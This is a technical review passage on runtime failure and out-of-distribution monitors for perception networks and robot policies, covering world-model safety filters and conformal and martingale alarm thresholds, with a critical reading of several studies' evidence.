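The premise about overlapping features applies less to foundation models, whose training rewards a much wider range of distinctions. Li and colleagues found that the overlap shrinks only slowly as models and datasets grow. With their largest model, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error was still more than 5% when the OOD images showed objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Some other models did well on this test partly because their training data included the larger collection from which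 the OOD images came. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) evaluates six foundation models without further training and also gives examples where their features separate images poorly.

The premise about unknown directions fully applies here, because a richer model also has more features that are irrelevant to any particular shift. Li and colleagues give the example of a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If the dataset contains equal numbers of dogs and cats, a model that learns how common each breed is will assign a typical dog a probability 100 times lower than a typical cat. This difference does not help detect a horse. A coarser representation, with only "dog" and "cat", would work better, but choosing it requires knowing what the detector is for.

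The best reply is that engineers often know what the detector is for. A team working on a braking system can list the conditions that matter and test whether a given set of features reveals them. The benchmark of Keser and colleagues shows that features can reveal dense fog. This result is compatible with the argument of Li and colleagues, which implies that success on fog is weak evidence about a shift that nobody has tested. Keser and colleagues also used results on OOD images to identify the best detector among 95 combinations of network and score.

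*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure based on entropy to select useful intermediate layers of a pretrained network without OOD data. Adding these layers improved detection by up to 10% on very different images and by over 7% on similar ones.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) uses eight measurements of a network's features to predict which detection scores will suit it. The measurements include how tightly each class clusters around its mean and how evenly the means are spread. The researchers learned the relationship from networks of one architecture and used it to recommend a shortlist of scores for networks of another. Average regret, the gap in performance between the best score on the shortlist and the best score available,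 was 55 to 80% lower than with the strongest single score used everywhere.

This is evidence that the choice need not be a guess, but the comparison favours the shortlist because it counts only the shortlist's best member. An engineer without OOD data would not know which member that is. The method also learned from earlier OOD tests on other networks, so it still relies on knowledge about known shifts.

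Engineers can also supply examples of OOD images during training. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice. In a separate experiment, training a network to be uncertain about OOD examples reduced its accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions by more than 10%, and a car needs that accuracy in ordinary bad weather.

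### Predicting missed people

Another option is to predict one kind of failure, for which labels exist, instead of trying to detect everything unfamiliar. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) presents a monitor that predicts whether YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, has missed a person in an image. The paper labels an image unsafe if at least one person in it has no sufficiently overlapping box from YOLOv8.

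The monitor compares YOLOv8's internal features with DINO's features for the whole image. It first merges YOLOv8's features at three scales, for small, medium and large objects, and relates them to the DINO features. Two small encoders then produce vectors a and b of 64 numbers each, one for each network. The score is the cosine of the angle between them,

s = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Training makes the angle small when YOLOv8 found everyone and large when it missed someone. YOLOv8 and DINO themselves stay unchanged.

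The angle is meant to make the monitor warn by default. Two random vectors of 64 numbers are nearly at right angles, with a cosine rarely more than 0.25 from zero, while the monitor accepts an image only if the cosine exceeds 0.843. The design is sensible, but it does not guarantee a warning for every unfamiliar image, because such images do not produce random vectors. If an unfamiliar image's features overlap with those of safe images, the monitor will accept it.

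The researchers trained and tested the monitor on photographs of people from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Without a monitor, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in the test images. With the monitor's threshold set for 5% false alarms, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted. Three OOD methods applied to YOLOv8's features reached 65.1 to 65.5%, hardly better than accepting every image. The monitor's AUROC for separating safe from unsafe images was 0.929, compared with 0.543 for the best of the three OOD methods.

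Most of this advantage seems to come from the labels and from combining the two networks. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the angle with an ordinary classifier that used the same features and labels, recall fell only to 83.7%. The choice of foundation model also made little difference, with recall between 84.4 and 85.1% for DINO, DINOv2, CLIP and another model. The monitor may also benefit from rejecting crowds, because a picture of twenty people is more likely to include one that YOLOv8 missed. Rejecting crowds is reasonable, but a car that rejected every crowded street would often have to use its fallback.

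The improvement is much smaller on unfamiliar kinds of image. With the same threshold, recall in rain, snow and fog rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Average recall across weather, cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects and tattoos rose from 29.1% to 34.2%, compared with 32.8% for a nearest-neighbour score. The paper's conclusion also gives 85% recall on new domains, but its results contradict this. The monitor is therefore useful mainly for failures on familiar kinds of image, where OOD detection contributes almost nothing. It has to run both large networks, and its speed is unknown.

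### Checking that the runway features are there

Valentin and colleagues use the features of the monitored network itself, but first work out which ones its answer should depend on. Their network estimates the positions of a runway's four corners. It divides the image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and computes a vector z of 384 numbers for each patch. The researchers then look for 512 directions, which they call atoms, such that a few of them are enough to reconstruct any patch:

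z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂,

with at most eight of the coefficients x different from zero. These combinations explain more than 90% of the variation in the patch vectors. A single atom is easier to interpret than a single number in z. Some atoms respond to runway edges or threshold markings, and others to the textures of a particular simulator.

The researchers separate the two kinds of atom automatically. Their images all show runway approaches and come from four sources, two simulated and two based on satellite pictures. An atom that is active equally often in every source probably represents the runway ("content"), whereas one active mainly in a single source probably represents that source's appearance ("style"). Each atom's score is the standard deviation of its four activation rates divided by their mean. An atom active in 10% of patches from every source scores 0, and one active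 in 40% of patches from one source and none from the others scores about 1.7. The researchers treat the lower-scoring half of the atoms as content.

The researchers next estimated how much the corner positions depend on each atom by multiplying the atom's average activation by its weight in the network's last layer. Content atoms accounted for about 82% of the total. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the network is accurate, because a version trained without pretraining had a similar share (80%) and a larger median error (3.2 pixels instead of 1.9).

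The monitor itself is a logistic regression on the list of active atoms. If aⱼ is 1 when atom j is active and 0 otherwise, the estimated probability that the image is usable is

p = σ(b + β₁a₁ + … + β₅₁₂a₅₁₂),

where σ converts any number into a probability. The researchers require b to be at most zero and every β to be at least zero. An image without any of the relevant atoms therefore counts as unusable, and each active atom can only raise the probability. A penalty on the size of the weights reduced the list to 34 atoms, of which 78% were content. An engineer or a regulator can inspect a list of that length and see which atoms were missing when the monitor rejected an image.

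The AUROC of 0.96 comes from an easy test. The usable images were crops that contained the runway, and the unusable ones were crops from the same pictures with all four runway corners outside the frame. The monitor therefore learned to tell whether a runway was present, not whether the estimated corners were accurate. The division into content and style also depends on the four sources. If all of them show clear skies, an atom that responds to clear skies would count as content, and the monitor might treat good weather as evidence of a runway. A harder test would use hazy approaches with the runway in view and check whether the rejected images were the ones with large position errors.

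## Monitoring robot policies and learned world models

The runway network makes one prediction per image, which engineers can check against the true positions of the runway's corners. A robot policy outputs actions over time, and engineers often can't tell whether they were right until the run ends. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which follow written instructions.

For these policies, unfamiliar inputs and failures overlap only partly. *VLA-Scope* collected 1,400 simulated runs of OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action model, with changes such as different lighting, a moved camera or a reworded instruction. The policy still completed its task in 751 of them. Even on unaltered images, another version of OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 runs in Mahato and Ren's *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026). VLA-Scope would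 not have warned of such failures, because it estimates the risk of failure only after classifying the opening image and instruction as unfamiliar.

Several actions may also be right in the same situation. A robot stacking three blocks can choose among six arrangements, so its policy may propose very different movements without making a mistake.

### FIPER: unfamiliar observations and scattered actions

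Römer and colleagues designed FIPER for policies that generate actions by random sampling. At each decision, such a policy proposes a chunk, a short sequence of future actions. The robot carries out the first few actions, and then the policy plans again. FIPER computes one score from the observations and another from the proposed actions. It needs only successful runs for training.

The observation score uses random network distillation. Two small networks receive the output of the policy's own image encoder. One of them, g, has random weights that never change. The other, f, learns to reproduce g's output on observations from successful runs. The score for an observation O is

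s(O) = ‖f(O) − g(O)‖.

f was not trained to match g on unfamiliar observations, so their outputs tend to differ there. Because FIPER reuses the policy's encoder, it can be trained on a few dozen runs, but it cannot detect changes that the encoder fails to capture. Any detector that uses the monitored network's own features has this limitation.

For the action score, FIPER samples many action chunks for the same observation and measures how scattered they are. Variance would be a poor measure because it can be higher when the policy has two sensible plans than when its movements are spread evenly. Suppose a robot has to reach around a cup and FIPER samples eight movements. If four pass 10 cm to the left of the cup and four pass 10 cm to the right, the variance is 100 cm². If the eight are evenly spaced between those extremes, several would hit the cup, but the variance is only 43 cm².

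Entropy ranks the two cases correctly. FIPER divides the range of positions into bins and computes the entropy −Σ p log p, where p is the share of samples in each bin. The two clear plans give log 2, or about 0.69. Eight movements in eight different bins give log 8, or about 2.08. FIPER does this for every future step in the chunk and sums the results.

Both scores can rise briefly in a successful run, for example when the policy chooses between two good plans. FIPER therefore adds up each score over a sliding window of recent decisions and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. Adding over the whole run would delay the alarm, because the total mainly reflects how long the run has lasted, and failed runs last longer. Conformal calibration sets the thresholds, using the scores of successful runs to limit false alarms.

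Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left alone, was 0.78. The best of four earlier methods reached 0.69. The rule for combining the scores and the type of threshold both made a large difference:

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average detection time, as a share of the longest allowed run |
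|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Simple time-varying | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Both scores are high | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Either score is high | Simple time-varying | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |
| Either score is high | Constant | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |

The main result comes from the simple time-varying threshold in the top row. The paper proves a limit on false alarms for the band and the constant threshold, but not for this one. The proof also requires separate runs for training f and for calibration, but the researchers used the same runs for both.

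Most of the benefit of combining the scores came from pushing a chair, where accuracy rose from 0.80 with the action score alone to 0.96 with FIPER. It rose from 0.82 to 0.85 for folding a rope and stayed within 0.01 for sorting, stacking and pushing a T-shaped block. The researchers chose the window length and threshold type that worked best across these five tasks, so accuracy on a new task would probably be somewhat lower.

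### Two warning signals from a world model

A latent world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action:

ẑₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ).

At the next time step, the encoder computes the actual latent state zₜ₊₁ from the new observation. Comparing this state with the predicted one can reveal faults such as lost tyre grip, which no single image shows.

Many world models output a probability distribution for the next state, with a standard deviation for each latent dimension. The average of these standard deviations is the predicted uncertainty, which is available before the robot acts. The prediction error, ‖zₜ₊₁ − ẑₜ₊₁‖², is available only afterwards. The predicted uncertainty can be low even when the prediction is wrong, and the prediction error can be high when a single prediction misses a normal outcome.

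Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, tested both signals on a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. Their world model works in the latent space of NVIDIA's Cosmos tokenizer, a network pretrained to compress video. Because the tokenizer already handles the compression, the world model has only 569,700 trainable parameters, about a twentieth as many as the next-best method. They trained it only on successful runs, using recent images from the gripper cameras, the robot's joint positions and the motor commands as inputs.

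Predicted uncertainty classified 92.0% of the test runs correctly, and prediction error classified 87.9% correctly. Ward and colleagues suggest that prediction error can be low even in unfamiliar conditions because one prediction can match the outcome by chance. In one failed run, the uncertainty rose sharply before the robot dropped the cable. It also rose during aborted grasps, which are not failures but were rare in training.

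The test set had only seven successful and nine failed runs, and both percentages varied by about six points with the choice of calibration runs, so the ranking of the two signals is uncertain. A technician steered the robot remotely, so the test shows that the monitor can detect a fumbled cable, but not how it would work with a learned policy.

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, ran a larger test and got a very different result. They used four surgical robot tasks, two of them simulated, with 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. Their world model learns to turn random noise into a plausible latent state four steps ahead, given recent images and the robot's commands. To score an outcome, they run this transformation backwards from the observed latent state. If the outcome is abnormal, the resulting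 point should be unusually far from the centre of the noise distribution.

With the wrist camera, this score caught 95.6% of the failures and flagged 2.5% of the successful runs. On the same world model, prediction error caught 19.7% of the failures and predicted uncertainty caught only 4.1%. The uncertainty test did not exactly repeat Ward and colleagues' method, because it used the spread of 16 sampled predictions instead of standard deviations that the model outputs directly. But the reason for the poor result is general. Predicted uncertainty does not depend on what happens next, so it may not rise when a needle slips out of the gripper. Teams that build a world model therefore need to test the score as carefully as the model.

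Detection fell to 83.4% without the robot's commands. The choice of camera mattered more, as the same method caught only 46.2% of failures from a fixed camera, probably because the contact between tool and tissue is small in the picture. The method also did better on failures that the researchers caused deliberately (98.7% with the wrist camera) than on the policy's own mistakes (87.8%). The average detection delay was 0.98 seconds.

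### Why nineteen runs

Huang and colleagues calibrated each task on 19 successful runs, with the aim of raising an alarm in at most 5% of new successful runs. They took the highest score from each run and sorted these N peaks from smallest to largest. The threshold is the peak in position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the permitted false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With N = 19 and α = 0.05, k is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest peak. With 18 runs, 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, and there is no nineteenth peak. Only an infinite threshold, which never triggers an alarm, would then keep the promise.

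k cannot exceed N, so α must be at least 1/(N + 1). If a new successful run is like the 19 earlier ones, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest peak, so the new run exceeds all the others with probability 1/20, or 5%.

With the minimum of 19 calibration runs, one run with an unusually high peak sets the threshold by itself and could make the monitor miss many failures. Huang and colleagues tested this by randomly choosing the 19 runs 500 times. Detection with the wrist camera averaged 94.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points, so the choice of runs mattered little here.

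By the same arithmetic, the ten calibration runs in FIPER's real-robot tests cannot support a level below 1/11, or about 9%, yet Römer and colleagues averaged their results over levels from 1% to 10%. Ward and colleagues used a level of 15%, which is above the 12.5% minimum for their seven runs.

### Overruling unsafe actions

A latent safety filter uses a world model to check each action before the robot carries it out. If the predicted future is unsafe, the filter substitutes an action from a fallback policy.

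The filter needs a safety margin ℓ(z), which is positive in safe latent states and negative in failures. A classifier learns this margin from labelled examples. The filter also needs a value V(z), the lowest margin the robot will reach from z if it takes the safest available actions from then on. Leaving out a discount factor used in training, V satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(f(z, a))}.

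An arm swinging towards a vase may still have a positive margin but a negative V, because it can no longer stop in time. The filter accepts an action if V at the predicted next state is above a small threshold.

The filter does this calculation entirely inside the world model, so it can be wrong wherever the model is. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that must avoid two regions, one of which it never enters in the training data. When the model was used to predict the car driving into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place outside it. Each predicted state looked normal, so a detector that checked only those states would have missed the error.

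Their filter, UNISafe, therefore checks the transition from one state to the next. It trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree:

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each distribution),

where H is entropy. If all the networks predict the same broad distribution, the outcome is noisy but well understood, and u is zero. If they predict different distributions, the training data did not settle the question, and u is large. UNISafe then replaces the safety margin with

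min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive constant and ε is a threshold set by conformal calibration. The margin becomes negative when u exceeds ε, so the filter treats uncertain states as failures. Because V depends on future margins, the fallback policy also learns to steer away from these states in advance.

Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026) showed this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car that moves 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone absent from the training data. The networks kept making nearly identical predictions, so their disagreement stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the car hit an obstacle. But the prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone.

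Cao and Bansal's own filter, published in September 2026, uses this error. It draws a ball around the predicted latent state and takes the lowest V inside it, so it acts on the worst outcome that recent errors make plausible. The radius of the ball is the 1 − αₜ quantile of past prediction errors, up to a fixed maximum, and αₜ changes after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With the researchers' settings, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each error beyond the radius lowers αₜ by 0.04, which widens the ball. Each error within it raises αₜ by 0.01. The two balance when one error in five exceeds the radius.

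In simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the researchers altered the timing of the model's predictions or delayed its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled because it repeatedly classified the arm's situation as unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than two filters without UNISafe's uncertainty check.

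They then compared the four filters in 480 runs on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. With delayed images, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as theirs. These runs replayed recorded motions that did not adapt when a filter intervened, so they could not show whether the filters would make a robot stall. The search for the worst outcome takes about 40 milliseconds per step, which is within the arm's limit of 67 but longer than the 17 or 18 the other filters take. The method also has to observe an error before it can respond, although it starts each run with the largest permitted ball.

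*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) keeps UNISafe's uncertainty penalty and adds a learned disturbance that shifts the model's predictions. Training can then cover a range of plausible next states instead of a single predicted one.

### When safe and unsafe states share a latent

If the encoder maps a safe and an unsafe situation to the same latent state, the filter must accept both or reject both, however well it is calibrated.

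*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proposes a way to measure how conservative these filters are. The method groups recorded actions with known outcomes into cells of similar latent states and actions. It then calculates the overlap, which is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. Suppose one cell holds 40 safe actions, another holds 50 safe and one unsafe, and a third holds 10 safe and nine unsafe. The last two cells hold 60 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 0.6.

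The overlap is also the smallest share of safe actions that a filter with one decision per cell can refuse while rejecting every unsafe action in the data. Such a filter must refuse every cell that contains an unsafe action, along with all the safe actions in that cell, and it reaches the minimum by refusing only those cells.

The researchers tested three encoders in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a randomly placed block. The block was visible only in the camera images. They built a filter on each encoder and set its threshold to accept about 2% of unsafe actions:

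| Encoder used by the filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world model's own | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The world model's own, trained with safety labels as well | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 0.44–0.46 | 16% | 3% | 72% |

A block hazard is an action that is unsafe only because of the block. The filter on the world model's own encoder accepted 15% of these while staying within its overall limit of 2%, because walls caused most of the hazards. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other, but this filter always made the same decision for both. The encoder's input images showed the block, but the encoder discarded that information. The filter with the separate encoder was correct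 on both scenes in 86% of the pairs.

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of runs ended against a wall and 11% against the block. The filter with a separate encoder reduced these to 6% and 1%. This is good evidence for giving the filter its own encoder, though it comes from one maze and one world model. The overlap also depends on how finely the latent states are grouped into cells. With twice as many cells, it fell to about 0.85 for the world model's encoder and 0.37 for the separate one, so the world model's encoder still had the larger overlap. A trained filter can make finer distinctions than the cells do, so its refusal rate can be well below the overlap, as it was here.

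### Failure detectors under changed conditions

Several monitors learn from labelled failures as well as successes. They usually use a small network, called a probe, trained to predict failure from the policy's internal activations. This avoids alarms about inputs that are unfamiliar but harmless, but the probe may learn signs that predict failure only under the training conditions.

Mahato and Ren trained a probe on runs in which a black rectangle hid part of the image. It distinguished the steps just before a failure from earlier ones in such runs with an AUROC of 0.972. When they shifted the image around instead, the AUROC fell to 0.689. The 0.972 is also inflated because the training and test runs began from the same positions. With a threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from unaltered runs, the probe still raised 3.32 separate warnings per unaltered run.

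*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the calibration runs do not match the conditions of use. It starts from SAFE, an earlier probe with conformal thresholds, and tests it with clutter, new objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. SAFECAST then adds runs with deliberate changes, mainly distracting objects and paraphrased instructions, to both the training and calibration data. The table gives F1 scores averaged over a wide range of thresholds. π₀ and π₀-FAST are two related vision-language-action models.

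| Policy and setting | Always predicting failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π₀, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π₀-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The added runs helped in every case, but on the real robot with π₀, both detectors scored lower than an alarm that is always on. Such an alarm would be useless in practice, and it scores well partly because more than half of those test runs failed. Still, the detectors' low scores show that they missed many failures. At a nominal false-alarm level of 5%, which is closer to what an operator would choose, SAFE's F1 score was 0.15 and SAFECAST's was 0.24. Changing only the training data gave 0.41, so also changing the calibration runs lowered the score at that level.

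The detector generally did worse when the researchers pooled all the kinds of change they had tried, including different lighting and table textures, than when they used only distracting objects and paraphrases. They also state that adding changed runs does not restore the conformal guarantee for conditions that those runs do not represent.

A more recent probe performs better. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Bhatt, Scheutz and Topcu (2026) trained a probe on the part of each run just before the failure and set limits on both missed failures and false alarms. On tasks absent from training, the probe stayed within these limits in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the other methods they tested.

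## Turning scores into alarms with a known false-alarm rate

The braking system processes 20 frames a second, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of normal frames would raise about 720 false alarms an hour. Engineers therefore need an alarm based on many frames, and a way to calculate its false-alarm rate.

### The conformal p-value

The conformal p-value puts a new frame's nonconformity score s on a common scale by ranking it among n calibration scores:

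p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as s) / (n + 1).

If 20 of the braking system's 2,040 calibration images score at least as high as a new frame, p is 21/2,041, or about 0.01. A single-frame detector flags the frame when p is at most α, the permitted false-alarm rate.

The limit on false alarms depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the data is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though each card changes the odds for the next.

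The proof is short. Sort the new score and the n calibration scores together, from largest to smallest. If they are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions. In position k it has k − 1 calibration scores above it, so p = k/(n + 1). The detector raises an alarm only if k is at most α(n + 1), and the probability of that is

⌊α(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Tied scores can only make p larger, so the limit still holds. With 2,040 calibration images and α = 1%, the false-alarm probability is 20/2,041, or 0.98%.

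The 1 in the numerator counts the new frame itself. Cai and Koutsoukos left it out and divided by n, so their p-value is zero whenever a frame scores higher than every calibration image. One normal frame in 2,041 scores that high by chance.

The proof limits the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate, because it works for any score, even a useless one. A detector that assigned random scores would flag at most 1% of normal frames but miss about 99% of the OOD ones.

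The false-alarm limit is also only an average over all normal conditions. If speed-limit signs appear in 1% of frames, a detector that flags every sign and nothing else meets the limit but would be a nuisance on a road with many signs. Engineers who want the limit to hold both at night and by day need a separate calibration set for each. The limit also averages over the possible calibration sets. With any one set of 2,040 independent images, the long-run rate could easily be 0.2 percentage points above or below 0.98%.

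A stricter threshold on single frames would not reduce hourly false alarms enough, so combining frames is more promising. The smallest p-value that 2,040 calibration images can produce is 1/2,041, and normal frames would still reach it about 35 times an hour. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would require at least 71,999 calibration images and a score threshold so high that many OOD frames would go undetected.

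### Betting against normal data

Imagine a gambler who bets that the incoming frames are not normal. The gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes all of it on every frame, and each p-value determines what the bet pays. In the power martingale, the gambler's capital after n frames is

M = εp₁^(ε−1) × εp₂^(ε−1) × … × εpₙ^(ε−1),

where the exponent parameter ε is a number between 0 and 1. If the frames are normal and p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average of εp^(ε−1) is exactly 1. The bet is then fair, and the capital neither grows nor shrinks on average. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

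With ε = 0.5, each frame multiplies the capital by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the capital unchanged, and a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5. Starting from a capital of 1, ten p-values of 0.01 raise it to about 9.8 million, and ten p-values of 0.5 reduce it to about 0.03.

The best exponent depends on how small the p-values will be after a change, which nobody knows in advance. The mixture martingale avoids the choice by spreading the initial unit evenly over all exponents from 0 to 1:

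M = ∫₀¹ (εp₁^(ε−1) × … × εpₙ^(ε−1)) dε.

Ten p-values of 0.01 then give a capital of about 184 million, and ten of 0.5 give about 0.2. *An optimality property of the Bayes-Kelly algorithm* (2024) treats the score and the betting rule as separate choices. Any pair gives a valid test if the observations are independent draws from one distribution, and the choice of pair determines how quickly the capital grows once they no longer are.

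The alarm goes off when the gambler's capital reaches a threshold C. By Ville's inequality, a martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative has a probability of at most 1/C of ever reaching C. Suppose the gambler stops betting once the capital reaches C. Because the bets are fair, the average capital over all outcomes cannot exceed 1. That average is at least C times the probability of reaching C, so the probability is at most 1/C. An alarm at C = 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of going off falsely during a normal drive of any length, whereas the single-frame threshold has a 1% chance on every frame.

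The weakness is that the gambler loses heavily while everything is normal. With ε = 0.5, a typical minute of normal driving reduces the capital to around 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If heavy rain then gave every frame a p-value of 0.01, the capital would take 144 frames, or about seven seconds, to get back to 1, and by then the car in the braking experiment would have reached the obstacle.

The cumulative sum procedure (CUSUM), which dates from 1954, removes this handicap. It adds up the logarithms of the payoffs but never lets the total fall below zero:

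Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log fₜ),

where fₜ is the payoff factor for frame t. The alarm goes off when Sₜ exceeds a threshold τ. In effect, the gambler gets a fresh unit whenever the capital drops below 1. With unlimited fresh units a false alarm will come eventually, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. Engineers can still limit how often false alarms occur, and Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, reviews such limits for conformal versions of CUSUM and of the related Shiryaev–Roberts procedure.

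The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure starts a new gambler with one unit at every frame and adds up all the gamblers' capital. In normal conditions the total grows by one unit per frame on average, so it takes at least C frames on average to reach C. CUSUM follows only the richest gambler, whose capital cannot exceed the total, so at the same threshold its false alarms are no more frequent. At 20 frames a second, setting C to 72,000 gives an average of at least an hour between false alarms and makes τ about 11.2. Seven consecutive frames with p-values of 0.01 would cross that threshold in about a third of a second. This alarm would work very well if the p-values from successive frames were independent.

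### The braking experiments

Cai and Koutsoukos put these parts together in 2020 for the braking camera. Their VAE detector computes a p-value for each of N reconstructions of a frame. It combines the N p-values into a mixture martingale Mₜ and accumulates its logarithm:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log Mₜ − δ).

The constant δ keeps the sum from rising steadily in normal conditions. With N = 10 and δ = 6, if all ten p-values are equal, the sum rises only when they are below about 0.065. The Deep SVDD detector produces only one score per frame, so it computes Mₜ from the last N frames. It doesn't use CUSUM and raises an alarm when log Mₜ exceeds τ.

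The researchers tested both detectors on 200 simulated approaches. The rain setting started between 0 and 10, then began rising after 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, by 0.1 to 0.5 per frame. It stayed within the training limit of 20 in 108 approaches and exceeded it in 92.

| Detector | N | δ | τ | False alarms (108 normal episodes) | Misses (92 OOD episodes) | Average delay, frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
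| VAE | 5 | 5 | 42 | 2 | 0 | 17.91 |
| VAE | 5 | 5 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 19.84 |
| VAE | 10 | 6 | 156 | 0 | 0 | 18.65 |
| VAE | 10 | 10 | 106 | 0 | 0 | 19.30 |
| VAE | 20 | 16 | 250 | 2 | 0 | 17.63 |
| VAE | 20 | 18 | 240 | 0 | 0 | 18.46 |
| Deep SVDD | 5 | – | 8 | 2 | 0 | 15.12 |
| Deep SVDD | 5 | – | 9 | 1 | 0 | 20.85 |
| Deep SVDD | 10 | – | 12 | 1 | 0 | 14.38 |
| Deep SVDD | 10 | – | 14 | 0 | 0 | 17.78 |
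| Deep SVDD | 20 | – | 16 | 1 | 0 | 12.02 |
| Deep SVDD | 20 | – | 17 | 0 | 0 | 13.29 |

The average delays range from 0.6 to just over 1 second, measured from the frame in which the rain setting passed 20. The setting rises by only 2 to 9 points in 19 frames, so for part of each delay the rain was barely heavier than in training.

Accumulating evidence across frames clearly reduced false alarms. At about seven seconds per episode, a detector that flagged 1% of single frames would have raised roughly 150 false alarms in the normal episodes, and these detectors raised at most two. But the 108 normal episodes total about 13 minutes of driving, far too little to establish a rate per hour. The researchers also chose δ and τ by searching for settings with an average delay under 25 frames, apparently on the same 200 episodes. In their 2022 paper, Cai and Koutsoukos reported further settings with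 no false alarms. With N = 5, changing the VAE detector's δ and τ from 5 and 49 to 6 and 43 made it miss one episode.

The 2022 paper also tests the detectors on real images from a driving dataset collected by Ford. One cloudy drive over freeways and bridges provided 3,556 images for training and 889 for calibration. The OOD episodes came from a sunny drive through residential streets. Across 50 normal and 50 OOD episodes of 20 seconds each, the detectors raised no false alarms and missed at most one OOD episode. Without saliency maps, the average delay was 1.4 to 1.9 seconds because the camera took only seven images a second. Both the weather and the type of road changed, so the OOD images contrasted strongly with the training images.

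In the painted-line trial, the detectors flagged all 105 episodes, 69 of which ended in a crash. The paper doesn't count false alarms on clean corners, so the trial shows that the detectors are sensitive to the lines but not how selective they are.

In *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees*, Yang, Kaur and colleagues (2024) later retested the VAE detector on 100 braking episodes. It raised false alarms in 2 of the 26 normal episodes and detected all 74 episodes with heavy rain. In the tests with painted lines, it raised the alarm an average of 21 frames, or about two seconds, before the crash. Their own detector gave 60 frames of warning.

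### Why the guarantee does not carry over

The VAE detector's ten p-values all come from the same camera frame. If the frame shows a speed-limit sign that the VAE reconstructs badly, all ten reconstructions will be poor, and the detector will count that one sign ten times as evidence that the frame is out-of-distribution.

Suppose that the ten p-values are practically identical. One normal frame in ten has a p-value of 0.1 or less, and ten values of 0.1 multiply the evidence by about 98 in the power martingale with ε = 0.5. By Ville's inequality, a factor that large should occur in at most about 1% of normal cases, but here it would occur in 10%. The factor should also average 1 over normal cases, but with ten identical p-values and 2,040 calibration images it averages about 18 billion, because the rare very small p-values produce such large factors.

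In 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos treated these p-values as independent. They withdrew that claim in their 2022 paper because the reconstructions come from a distribution that depends on the input. They also described the ways of combining several p-values as heuristic.

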